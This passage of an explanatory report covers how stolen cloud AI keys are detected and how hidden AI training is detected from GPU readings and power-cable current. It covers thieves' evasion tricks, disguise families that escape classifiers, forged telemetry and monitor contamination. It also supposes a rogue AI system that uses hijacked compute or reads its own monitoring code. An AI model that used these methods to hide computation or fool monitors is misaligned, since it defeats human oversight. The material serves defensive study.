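During the quiet days, the strongest evidence was spread across several victims' accounts. The thief's program used the two keys about a minute apart, day after day, and the first test was part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. AWS could compare those accounts, as it did when it recognised the November 2025 mining campaign, and so could a security company that had several of the victims as customers.

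Thieves have also made their tests of stolen keys harder to recognise. In 2024 they asked the model for a maximum of −1 tokens, an impossible number. The service returned an invalid-request error if the key had access to the model and denied access if it didn't, so the thief learned whether the key worked without generating any text. Sysdig published a rule that detects the invalid-request error. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"; Antipov, 2026) reports that by 2026 thieves were asking for one token instead. That request is valid and produces no error, so Sysdig's rule would miss it. Google advises customers to watch for tiny test requests, though a developer trying out a new program might send one too.

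A detection rule can also fail because the provider changes its service. AWS introduced a second way to call models, the Converse API, and thieves were using it within 30 days of its release. Its calls appear in the log under a different name, so a rule written for the old name would have missed those calls.

Known addresses and program names are weak evidence of stolen access. Unit 42's list of warning signs includes calls labelled "Go-http-client/2.0", but many legitimate programs use that label because it is the default for software written in Go, a common programming language.

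### Possible costs and actual charges

Sysdig's widely quoted figures of $46,000 and $100,000 a day are estimates of what a thief could spend. For the first, Sysdig took Claude 2's average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens and AWS's starting limit of 500,000 tokens a minute. It then assumed that a thief would use the whole limit in four regions, day and night:

(500,000 / 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

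The average price assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. Input tokens were cheaper, so traffic that was almost all input would have cost about half as much. In September 2024, Sysdig raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day because newer models such as Claude 3 Opus were more expensive.

Sysdig also observed actual bursts, including one on 11 July 2024 in which thieves made 61,000 calls in three hours. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, describes what is probably the same burst as 80,000 calls costing $24,000 to $30,000, apparently an estimate, since an invoice would give one number. At that pace, a full day would have cost about $200,000, so Sysdig's worst case was plausible.

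| Date | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $46,080 a day | Possible cost |
| July 2024 | $24,000–$30,000 in three hours | Reported bill for one burst |
| September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Possible cost |
| 2026 | Over $100,000 in one day | Charges in individual Mandiant cases |
| 2026 | Up to $1 million in total | Charges at some organisations before they cut off access |

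In the largest case described in detail, a thief who supplied keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim's token costs came to almost $1 million. If those calls account for the whole sum, they averaged nearly $2 each, at least five times as much as in the 2024 burst. Longer prompts and more expensive models could explain the difference. Some of the charges may also have come from calls made outside that period.

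Victims lose money only if they have to pay the charges. Unit 42 says they have very little recourse to recover the money, and that the cost could bankrupt a smaller business. Even at $14,000 a day, Parks spent the providers' money at about a seventh of the rate on the worst days Mandiant reported.

### How victims find out

Published cases seldom include what first alerted the victim. Unit 42 handled thefts in which exposed credentials were in use at a transfer station within minutes, and charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. It does not say how the victims discovered the thefts or how long that took. It does explain that victims can be slow to notice because many AI providers bill at the end of a cycle and set no limit on an account's use, to avoid interrupting a customer's work.

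Cost alerts shorten the delay, but an alert based on day-old billing data could arrive long after an eight-hour burst ends. Even a 40-minute delay would have cost the Jet Night victim more than $80,000 if all the charges fell within those eight hours.

The account's records can give a much earlier and more specific warning. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never activated the AI service that the thief used. Google recommends that companies treat any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. Such an activation resembles the sudden order of graphics processors in a hijacked account. Checking for new activations should cause few false alarms at a company with no AI projects, but it would cause many at a company whose developers try a new model every week.

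Use of an unfamiliar region can also be a warning, but the thief in the Wiz case got around it with global routing, which lets AWS process a request in whichever region has room. The key's settings allowed global routing, and the thief used it for every call. AWS rejected only about 6% of the calls for exceeding its limits, and a customer who already used global routing would have seen nothing odd about the regions.

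Staff may first report a theft as an outage, because a thief who uses up an account's whole quota also blocks the victim's own programs from the model. They will find the cause only if somebody checks who has been making the calls. In one of Mandiant's cases, the thief drained a company's quotas to serve the customers of a resale service called newapi.pro.

Jet Night reported several outages on its Telegram channel, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. This is indirect evidence that some victims notice, but it doesn't show how long they take or how many never do.

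A spending cap stops the calls once charges reach a fixed amount, even if nobody has noticed the theft, but it may also cut off the company during a busy week. Unit 42 warns that a thief who controls a privileged account can remove billing limits and turn off alerts. One thief in Mandiant's cases repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts, and watched the provider's billing page to see how much each had cost the victim. A separate cap on each account would have done little to limit the losses, but a cap on the whole company's spending would still have applied.

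### What the model's host can see

A cloud provider normally doesn't see the data of a tenant who runs their own model, but the host of a shared model has access to much more. It has to identify the account and count tokens for billing, and its computers have to process each prompt to answer it. Policy and contracts determine whether staff or software may examine the prompts.

The customer sees less than the host by default. On Bedrock, a customer can switch on a second log that stores full prompts and answers. Thieves in Sysdig's first case checked whether this log was on, and a common open-source proxy rejects AWS keys that have it enabled. By September 2024, some thieves were switching it off. CloudTrail records the command to do so, which gives the customer another sign to watch for.

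Other thieves were less careful, so Sysdig could read their prompts. About 95% of the content was role-play, much of it sexual. One user's prompt, for a university project on chatbots, contained enough personal detail for Sysdig to identify the user's university in Russia. Another user asked the model to write a script to further exploit the stolen access.

Content like this can show that an account is being misused when call counts are inconclusive. Korean role-play from a bank's account, for example, is obviously out of place. But Unit 42 says many transfer station customers are developers looking for cheap access, and their requests would be hard to tell apart from legitimate ones at a software company.

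A proxy also makes it harder for the host to tell who is using its model. The host can read the prompts, but those from different customers arrive mixed together under the victim's name. The proxy's operators can match each prompt to a paying customer, and SOCRadar reports that they store every prompt and answer, so they have the most complete record of who used the stolen inference. If a rogue AI system bought access this way, its prompts would look to the host like part of the victim's usage.

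### When there is no unusual bill

A stolen key costs the victim money with every call, whereas misuse of an exposed private server adds no such charge because the owner has already bought or rented the hardware. Symantec's researchers make this distinction in Poireault (2026), *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, saying that the victim loses processing time on a self-run model and is charged token fees for a commercial one. If the server has spare capacity, the owner may not notice any loss. The graphics processors will be busier than usual, but they will be doing the kind of work the owner installed them to do.

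The owner could still find strangers' IP addresses in the server's access log, but people who leave a server open without a password seem unlikely to keep such a log or read it.

Symantec detected its case with a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service and recorded more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. A decoy has no real customers, so apart from harmless scans, almost any attempt to use it is suspicious. It therefore avoids the base-rate problem that most detectors have.

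In the summer of 2026, the honeypot captured the full instructions of an AI agent designed to run on other people's models. The agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including searching for targets, stealing credentials and installing miners. Human operators had built it and set its goals, so it was not a rogue AI system. But it needed inference, and stealing that inference saved its operators money, kept them anonymous and protected them from account bans. The honeypot didn't run the agent's tools, and the number of real servers the agent used is unknown.

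Both cryptominers and LLMjackers can exploit an AI gateway, a server that passes an organisation's requests on to hosted models and so usually holds the credentials to pay for them. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July 2026 that intruders had used such gateways for cryptomining. An intruder who mines on the gateway uses its processor and has to contact a mining pool, which existing alarms can catch. If the same intruder instead sent prompts through the gateway, they would go to the usual destination under the usual account, and only the number of calls or their content would reveal the theft.

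Attackers can also avoid creating an unusual bill by using free services. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* reports that the malware LameHug gets its instructions from a language model through the free tier of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The host bears the cost, so no customer has reason to complain.

A patient thief can also hide within a paying customer's normal use. MSSP Alert puts one person's use at 500 to 1,000 calls a day or more. If a company's 200 users together make 100,000 calls a day, a thief who makes 1,000 similar calls a day adds 1% to the bill. Even a reseller could stay below a 20% alert threshold by rotating among keys. Spreading 500,000 calls a day over 100 companies of that size would add only 5% to each company's total.

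The thieves in the best-documented cases used each key as fast as they could. That makes sense for someone who expects to lose the key soon and has plenty of others. These cases make detection look easier than it would be against a thief or an AI system that needed one account to keep working for months.

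## Detecting disguised AI training from the graphics processor's own readings

A host can detect a stolen key from a bill or an account log, but it has to examine the computation itself to tell whether a rented machine is training an AI model. Gangwal and colleagues had used a random forest trained on labelled recordings to find miners. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari applied the same approach to AI training on graphics processors.

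Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to restrict the training of advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that such rules would still allow physics simulations, graphics rendering and the running of finished models, which gives a developer a reason to disguise training as one of these. Rahman's paper considers a tenant who hides training from a cloud provider and a hardware owner who hides it from a regulator. Neither is stealing computing power, but a rogue AI system training on a hijacked cloud account would be in much the same position as the tenant.

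### Nine readings, once a second

The classifier uses nine NVML readings: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and its memory, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the card. Software collects them once a second without measurably slowing the customer's work. A more detailed NVIDIA profiling tool, which another team used to identify inference workloads, makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long. The nine readings also reveal nothing about the customer's code, data or model weights.

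The graphics processor's own readings are fairly crude. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines memory utilisation as the percentage of a recent interval during which the card was reading or writing memory, so the figure doesn't show how much data moved. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, compared the built-in power readings with an external meter and found errors of about 5%. On two common AI cards, the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled power for only 25% of the running time. Built-in power readings have typically been averages, although NVIDIA added an instantaneous reading in 2023, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025).

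One reading a second is also slow for this purpose, because it can reliably capture only patterns that take at least two seconds to repeat. A large training run repeats its cycle of computing and communicating about once a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The classifier therefore probably depends mostly on slower changes, along with whatever irregular traces the faster cycle leaves in the samples.

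The main tests divide each recording into 30-second windows, which contain about 270 numbers each. Rahman and Tajdari calculate 166 features from every window:

- 13 statistics for each of the nine readings, such as the mean and the range, which makes 117;
- 15 measures of autocorrelation, meaning how closely utilisation, power or memory use resembles its own value 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier;
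- 34 others, including how steadily memory use rises and how much of the time the card is idle.

A random forest of 400 trees then classifies the workload in two stages. The first stage uses all the features to separate AI from other workloads. If the workload is AI, the second stage separates training from inference using only patterns over time, not the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. An evader therefore gains little by holding the power draw at a level typical of inference, and the same classifier can work on cards with very different power limits.

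To train and test it, the team recorded 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 hours of processor time. They used nine models of NVIDIA card, from a laptop chip to the B200, which is built for data centres. Of the runs, 867 were AI training, and 421 of those were disguised. The rest of the training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. Another 352 runs were inference and 185 were other work, including 36 of cryptocurrency mining, which this study treats as an innocent workload.

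### Why training looks different

For each token, a language model's forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the backward pass takes about twice as much. For a model with 7 billion weights, that gives

inference: 2 × 7 billion = 14 billion operations per token

training: 14 billion + 28 billion = 42 billion operations per token

Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much computation and energy as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a physical constraint that no disguise can remove. An evader can spread the energy use over a longer period or train less, but cannot skip the backward pass and still train the model in the usual way.

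The argument is sound, but it is about energy per token, and a host doesn't know how many tokens a card has processed. Suppose a card performs 400 trillion operations a second. It could run the 7-billion-weight model on about 28,600 tokens a second or train it on about 9,500. The card would be equally busy either way and might draw similar power. The energy per operation also varies, for example with the number format. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide.

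Rahman and Tajdari's measurements show why a snapshot isn't enough. They ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and calculated the arithmetic intensity of each, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. About 35% fell within the range that training occupies, so a rule based on that ratio would have wrongly flagged them as training.

The useful evidence is in how the readings change. Training repeats much the same steps on each batch of data, while the load from inference varies with the requests and the length of the answers. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a separate study on a single card, supports this. Its detector learned only from power readings taken while Llama language models were training. It placed the training of Qwen, another family of language models, close to that reference, and inference farther away. But the training of BERT, an older type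 of language model, fell nearer the detector's boundary for training, and the training of an image classifier fell well outside it. Different kinds of training evidently don't share one pattern, so a detector needs a wide range of examples.

It is unclear how much of the classifier's success the energy argument explains. Rahman and Tajdari say that features such as cumulative energy help catch the harder disguises, but they also say that the classifier distinguishes training from inference using only patterns over time. The argument explains why hiding training has drawbacks better than it explains how the classifier detects training.

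### How well it works

The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of windows from runs left out of its training data. It detected 98.9% of the AI training, with a false positive rate of 3.06%. Five-second windows worked almost as well. These figures cover nearly the whole corpus, so they include disguised training, but only of kinds the classifier had already seen.

The team also left one undisguised workload at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. Accuracy averaged 97.6%. This is a better test than the ones Gangwal and colleagues and Park and colleagues reported for innocent programs, because here the tested program was new to the classifier.

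The results on hardware not used in training are even better. Gangwal and colleagues had found that a mining signature from one processor model was useless on another. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight card models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work every time. Training on a variety of cards seems to be essential, since a classifier trained on a single consumer card was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre cards. The scores were probably also high partly because the classifier had been trained on many of the same programs running on other cards.

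Training that uses several cards at once was the easiest to detect. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, even with a disguise it had never seen. The cards have to exchange their results regularly, which adds a pattern that the evader must also hide. Rahman and Tajdari attribute some of this success to traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between cards. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier must have picked up its indirect effects, perhaps on power draw. The tests used at most eight cards in one machine, while the largest AI models train on thousands.

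A false positive rate of 3.06% would be hard to manage in a real data centre. There are 2,880 half-minute windows in a day, so a card that is never used for training would set off about 88 false alarms daily. In the test, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, but only because more than half of the windows contained training. If one window in a thousand contained training, about 3% of the alarms would be correct.

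As with MagTracer, waiting for many alarms in a row would remove only the random errors. The corpus also lacks some common cloud workloads, including inference services that answer many users at once. Until someone tests the classifier on those workloads, its false positive rate on a busy commercial cloud is unknown.

Correct alarms would also need further investigation, because the classifier flags training whether or not anyone has authorised it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* instead compares a card's activity with the work its operator has declared.

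### Five rounds against disguised training

In each of five rounds, the team then devised new disguises, measured how well the existing classifier detected them, and retrained it on the new examples. The disguises fell into 20 families in total. To test the retrained classifier, they left one family out of the training data and measured how often the classifier detected it.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected by the existing classifier | Detected after retraining on other disguises |
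|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the card looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one card | Combining earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several cards | Spreading the work between cards | 71–100% | About 100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

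The classifier caught every run that used a disguise it had trained on. For families of disguises left out of the training data, the detection rate averaged 95.2% when the evader had no inside knowledge, and 92.2% across all 20 families. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) gives the average across all 20 families as 98.2%, but that figure is the accuracy on the whole corpus.

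Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage. The averages overstate how secure that advantage is, because they give every family equal weight, whereas a real evader would look for the disguise that works best. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%. One from the first round, which required no knowledge of the classifier, evaded it about 41% of the time.

The retrained classifier had also learned from disguises similar to the one in the test. In Round 3, the existing classifier caught only about half of the training that was made to look like inference. Detection rose to at least 87% after retraining, even on a family left out of the training data, but by then the classifier had been trained on another disguise built on the same idea. Someone who invents a new kind of disguise would face the existing classifier, at least until the defender obtained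 examples. In this study the defender got examples at the end of every round, but in practice the defender would first have to discover the hidden training by some other means.

### An evader who knows the classifier

In Round 5 the evader could inspect the classifier built in Round 4, and the best attacks escaped it up to 94% of the time. Retraining the classifier on some of these attacks raised its detection rate on the others to 87% for full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights of an existing model, but only to 43% for low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which makes its trace in the readings much fainter.

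Rahman and Tajdari call Round 5 a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that this should be the normal assumption, because two states that don't trust each other would each insist on inspecting the detector before agreeing to it, so neither would need to steal it. The reply suggests making the method public but keeping the timing of the checks secret.

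A cloud provider doesn't have to publish its detector, and an outside thief may never see it. But an AI system that writes code for its own developer starts with the knowledge that the evader had in Round 5 if it can read the code repository containing the monitoring software.

Even a 43% detection rate could be enough against a long run. The rate applies to each window, so over an hour of 120 windows, hidden LoRA training would set off about 51 alarms, compared with about 4 for an innocent workload. A host could easily tell the two apart if errors were independent from window to window, but they probably aren't, because a disguise that works in one window is likely to work in the next. The 43% also comes from only three variants of a single family, so the rate for another variant could be very different.

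Rahman and Tajdari regard training on a single card as much less important than training on many, which makes sense for a treaty about the largest models. Single-card training matters more for stolen computing. A thief or an AI system with one hijacked card could not train a frontier model but could fine-tune a small one, and the classifier is weakest at detecting that kind of training.

### What disguise costs

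Disguised training is slower, much as throttled mining earns less. Rahman and Tajdari don't measure the loss directly, but they report how much other work or idle time the disguises added, which allows a rough estimate. Suppose an evader mixes training with N times as many tokens of inference. Training costs three units of computation per token and inference costs one, so the share left for training is

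training share = 3 / (3 + N)

The tests used values of N from 2 to 20. Training gets 60% of the card's computation when N is 2 and 13% when N is 20, at which point a day's training would take almost eight days. Other tests left the card idle up to 95% of the time, which would stretch a day's training to 20 days. Gargiulo and Kulp measured losses of a similar order, between 28% and 69%, for four disguises on their own equipment.

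Rahman and Tajdari believe that costs like these make it uneconomic to disguise the training of the largest AI models. That is plausible for a company that has to buy several times as many chips. But the estimate counts the added inference as waste, and a company that serves millions of users has plenty of real inference to run anyway. A thief using hijacked machines doesn't pay for the lost time. The LessWrong reply adds that people who want to cause a catastrophe may not care about the expense, since "they can pay and they can wait".

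An evader on stolen machines might try to recover the lost speed by using more cards. But cards training one model together have to exchange updates, and the classifier detects that kind of training best. The loss of speed is therefore an obstacle to training a large model in secret, but much less of one to a small fine-tuning job with no deadline.

Disguise can also leave evidence outside the graphics card. For 49 of the workloads, the team used a cheap smart plug to measure a desktop computer's total power draw. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68–80 watts more than NVML reported for the graphics card. Under four families of disguise, the difference rose to 180–230 watts because the disguise kept the ordinary processor busy, which the card's own readings can't show.

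### Readings that someone can forge

All these results assume the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and list what a host or regulator would need: a way of reading the card that the evader cannot tamper with, a cryptographic signature on each reading so that nobody can replace it in transit, and protection for the monitoring program itself. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the necessary tamper-resistant hardware and firmware did not yet exist.

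Without those protections, an evader doesn't need any of the 20 disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software could report values it never measured, or replay readings from a permitted workload while another runs. Retraining would not help against either method. The SANSAR malware has already falsified NVML readings on real servers, though far less carefully.

A cloud tenant whose virtual machine controls the card directly can forge the readings, just as a hardware owner can, although Rahman and Tajdari regard the tenant as less dangerous. The classifier is more reliable where the provider runs the driver itself and gives customers access only to containers or a managed training service.

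Custom low-level code is another untested threat. All the disguises were changes to programs written in PyTorch, a common AI toolkit. An expert who rewrote the code that runs on the card might change the genuine readings in ways the classifier wasn't trained on.

### Timing an untrusted card

Four months earlier, in February 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) started from the opposite assumption, that the evader may control both the host computer and the graphics processor. In its method, an outside computer sends the card a puzzle containing a fresh random number, then checks the answer and how long it took. The method doesn't use the card's own readings. Software can report a false power draw, but it can't make a card solve a puzzle faster than the hardware allows. A late answer suggests that the card is busy with something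 else.

One of the puzzles is the kind that miners solve: find an input whose hash meets a target. The solving time depends on luck and varies so much that its standard deviation equals its mean. After n puzzles, the average has a typical error of

1 / √n

of the true mean, so it takes about 100 puzzles to measure the card's speed to within 10%. A different puzzle consists of a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Its solving time is much more predictable, so fewer answers are enough. A third type multiplies large matrices and so competes directly with AI models for the parts of the chip that they use most.

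Monfared and colleagues ran these puzzles on cards that were also running language models. Answers generally took longer when the model was larger. On an older card, a model with 1.1 billion parameters slowed the hash puzzle moderately, and one with 7 billion slowed it more.

They also designed a test of the card's memory. The outside computer first fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment, it requests a hash that can be computed quickly only if the data are still in the card's memory. When the data were in the host computer's ordinary memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A language model with 72 billion parameters needed so much space that some of the data had to be moved, and the delay revealed the model's presence.

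These tests take up more of the card's resources than reading NVML does. The puzzles use power and slow down legitimate work if they run continuously. The memory test runs only occasionally and uses little power, but it occupies most of the memory a customer is paying for. It would be more practical on cards that are supposed to be idle, where the memory should be unused and any large model that needs it is there without permission.

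An evader with a second card of the same model could use it to answer the puzzles while the first card does the hidden work. Monfared and colleagues include a check based on small rounding differences between chips, but it identifies only the card's model, not the individual card.

The evidence is also more preliminary than Rahman and Tajdari's. Monfared and colleagues give no detection or false positive rates, and they tested the puzzles alongside inference but didn't try to distinguish inference from training. Their method estimates how busy a card is, while the NVML classifier identifies what kind of work the card is doing if the readings are genuine. A host could use the puzzles to check whether they are. If NVML shows an idle card but the puzzle answers keep arriving late, the readings are probably false.

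## Detecting AI training from outside the chip

An inspector or cloud provider who distrusts a graphics processor's own readings can measure the electricity entering it. In experiments published between September and November 2026, a probe on the power cable distinguished AI training from other work fairly reliably. Estimating how much hidden computation a card had done was much harder.

### A coil around the power cable

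The probe in these experiments was a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of coiled wire that closes around a cable. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too and induces a voltage in the coil:

V = M × (rate of change of I)

Here V is the voltage, I is the current in the cable and M is a constant that depends on the coil. Electronics add up the voltage over time to recover changes in the current. A steady current induces no voltage, so the coil can't measure a card's average power draw. Using the coil doesn't require cutting the cable, which MagTracer had found necessary for a current probe.

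An intruder who controls the server can falsify the numbers that NVML reports, but can change the current the card draws only by changing what the card computes. To disguise training, the intruder therefore has to alter the training itself.

Somebody has to open the server to fit the coil. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an inspector who doesn't trust the owner would also need tamper-resistant equipment and probably continuous monitoring on site. A cloud provider watching its tenants already controls the building, so it mainly needs the equipment and a recorder that the tenants' machines can't reach.

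The coil also has to go around a power cable, and processors on a shared board may not have their own. The experiments used the H200 NVL, an NVIDIA data-centre card with its own power cable. Even then, the coil misses the current the card draws through its slot in the computer.

### The dip when the weights change

After the forward and backward passes, a training step ends with the optimiser update, which changes the weights. This update, which inference lacks, turned out to be the clearest sign of training. For each weight, the card fetches a few numbers from memory, does a little arithmetic and writes the result back. Memory probably can't supply the numbers as fast as the arithmetic units could use them, so those units spend much of the time waiting. The card's current falls briefly during the update, and its remaining fluctuations are mostly slow.

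Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, on a single H200. They ran each model in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that processes several batches of data before each update. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and matrix multiplication. They made ten five-second recordings of each of these 93 workloads, for a total of 930.

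Their detector is a two-stage random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's, but it uses 30 features of the current, most of which measure the share of the signal's power in different frequency bands. It separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%.

The team sampled the current about 10 million times a second, far more often than necessary. Almost all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and at 38,000 samples a second accuracy was still about 95%. At two bytes per sample, the lower rate would cut a day's data from about 1.7 terabytes per card to less than 7 gigabytes, so a host could plausibly record many cards.

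The laboratory conditions favoured the detector in one respect, because the team arranged the training so that every five-second recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. A developer who processes more data between updates, for ordinary reasons or to hide them, would leave some recordings with no update, and the detector would have to recognise training from the backward pass alone.

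### Four disguises and an extra rule

The team made another 680 recordings of disguised training. The table shows how often the detector still recognised it, first when it had learned from no disguised examples, and then when it had learned from the other three disguises. The ranges are 95% intervals that reflect how much the results varied between models.

| Disguise | Trained on ordinary work only | Also trained on the other three disguises |
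|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimiser update into small pieces, with inference in between | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling the training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training steps with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same LoRA disguise, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA changes so few weights that its optimiser update took up only about 50 milliseconds, or 1%, of a five-second recording that also contained decoy inference. The random forest averages its features over the whole recording, so such a short update barely changes them.

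The extra rule looks for the event itself. It slides a 20-millisecond window along the recording, finds the moment when the current's fluctuation is weakest, and calculates

dip depth = 1 − (average strength in the weakest 20 milliseconds / median strength)

The rule changes the verdict from inference to training if the dip is deep enough and more than half of the signal's power during the dip lies below 10,000 cycles a second. The frequency test is meant to exclude moments when the card is idle. In the setting that caught at least 98% of disguised LoRA, the dip had to exceed 0.32, and the disguised recordings typically reached about 0.68.

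The rule raised the false positive rate by 2.5 percentage points when the team set the threshold on some ordinary recordings and tested it on others. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so a card doing only permitted work could set off about 430 extra false alarms a day if real workloads resembled the recorded ones.

Splitting the optimiser update of a 20-billion-parameter model caused the smallest loss of training speed, 28%. Hiding LoRA on a 4-billion-parameter model caused the largest, 69%, which made training take more than three times as long. The 69% figure understates how much the disguise slows LoRA, because the team measured it against full fine-tuning, which is usually much slower than undisguised LoRA.

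A later test found a different weakness in the detector. Inference has two parts: prefill, which processes the prompt, and decode, which produces the answer token by token. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, much as training does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson) tests two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, rebuilt from their published data, on new recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the card, but it also labelled 100% of the prefill as training. The version trained only on ordinary work mislabelled just 2.4% of the prefill but entirely missed one of the three shared runs.

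Differences in equipment may explain part of this, because the rebuilt detector reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings. But every request to a language model involves some prefill, so a detector that always mistakes prefill for training would be useless to a company that runs language models. Neither version's training data indicated which error to expect.

### Learning only the permitted work

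Kimpson's alternative is to train a detector only on permitted work. The operator declares every kind of work a card will do, an inspector records examples, and the detector raises an alarm when the current looks different. The inspector doesn't need examples of forbidden training or of ways an evader might disguise it.

The detector is an isolation forest. Each of its 500 trees repeatedly picks a random feature of the current and splits the recordings at a random value. An unusual recording tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so the forest gives it a high score:

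score = 2^(−d / c)

Here d is the average number of splits needed to isolate the recording, and c is the number expected for a typical one. A typical recording scores about 0.5, and a very unusual one scores closer to 1. The inspector needs a second set of permitted recordings to choose the alarm threshold. The main test set the threshold so that about 5% of these windows would exceed it.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200. The card was permitted to sit idle or to run prefill and decode on a language model with 168 million parameters. The forbidden work was training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways, such as alternating it with inference, running both at once or capping the card's power.

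The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. When run continuously, it also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference. An alarm was already active when 47 of these episodes began. For the other 141, the median delay before detection was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the card was idle for about 8.35 of those hours. It was producing answers for less than half an hour, and the test included no prefill. The monitor raised no false alarms while the card was producing answers, but that period was too short to rule out a rate as high as about six an hour, or 150 a day.

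The scores for permitted and forbidden work also overlapped slightly. Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Because the score didn't separate training from non-AI work, an alarm indicates only that work is undeclared, and a higher score doesn't make training more likely. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the card ran undeclared non-AI work.

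This method suits a cluster that its owner uses for a short list of jobs, such as serving one model, but not a public cloud, whose customers declare nothing and change their programs whenever they like. Even on a cluster with a fixed purpose, the list could be long. Kimpson tested one small model on one card, and didn't test how well the method works with many models and irregular demand.

### Loud and silent failure

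A monitor that learns from recordings of permitted work raises false alarms if a permitted workload is entirely missing from them. Without any recordings of the idle card, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the card was idle. An inspector would notice this immediately and could record the missing work.

A silent failure is more dangerous, because the monitor stops detecting some forbidden work without raising more false alarms. This can happen if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording.

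In Kimpson's test, the inspector set the threshold at the score that 5% of the windows exceed, using 340 windows of permitted work (about half an hour of recording). Adding 18 windows of ordinary training, roughly a minute and a half, brought the total to 358, and 5% of 358 is 17.9. The training windows had high scores and filled almost exactly that top 5%, so the threshold rose to about the lowest score among them.

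One hidden run, in which training and inference shared the card without throttling, scored slightly lower than ordinary training. The monitor's detection rate for that run fell from 100% to zero. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so an inspector who tested the monitor with an ordinary training run would have concluded that it worked.

Contaminating the other set of recordings, the 680 windows of permitted work used to train the forest, had a different effect. With 50 windows of AI training added, the monitor missed all of a full fine-tuning run but still caught all the LoRA training. An honest mistake can also make the monitor fail silently. If the inspector used recordings of the idle card to set the threshold but not to train the forest, idle time looked so unusual that the threshold rose above the score of every window in which AI training shared the card with inference.

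To prevent contamination, the inspector has to control the recording sessions and make sure no training can run during them. The sessions also have to cover several days, because a short reference recorded on one day wrongly flagged an average of 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with known examples of forbidden work. These examples have to resemble permitted work as closely as an evader's hidden training might, because a monitor whose threshold is slightly too high would still catch an obvious example. The inspector therefore needs examples of disguised training to check that the monitor works, even though building it doesn't require them.

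### Why the amount of computation is hard to measure

An inspector might look for undeclared computation instead of trying to recognise training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests estimating a data centre's total computation with sensors such as power meters, then checking whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Any surplus would be suspicious, regardless of its purpose.

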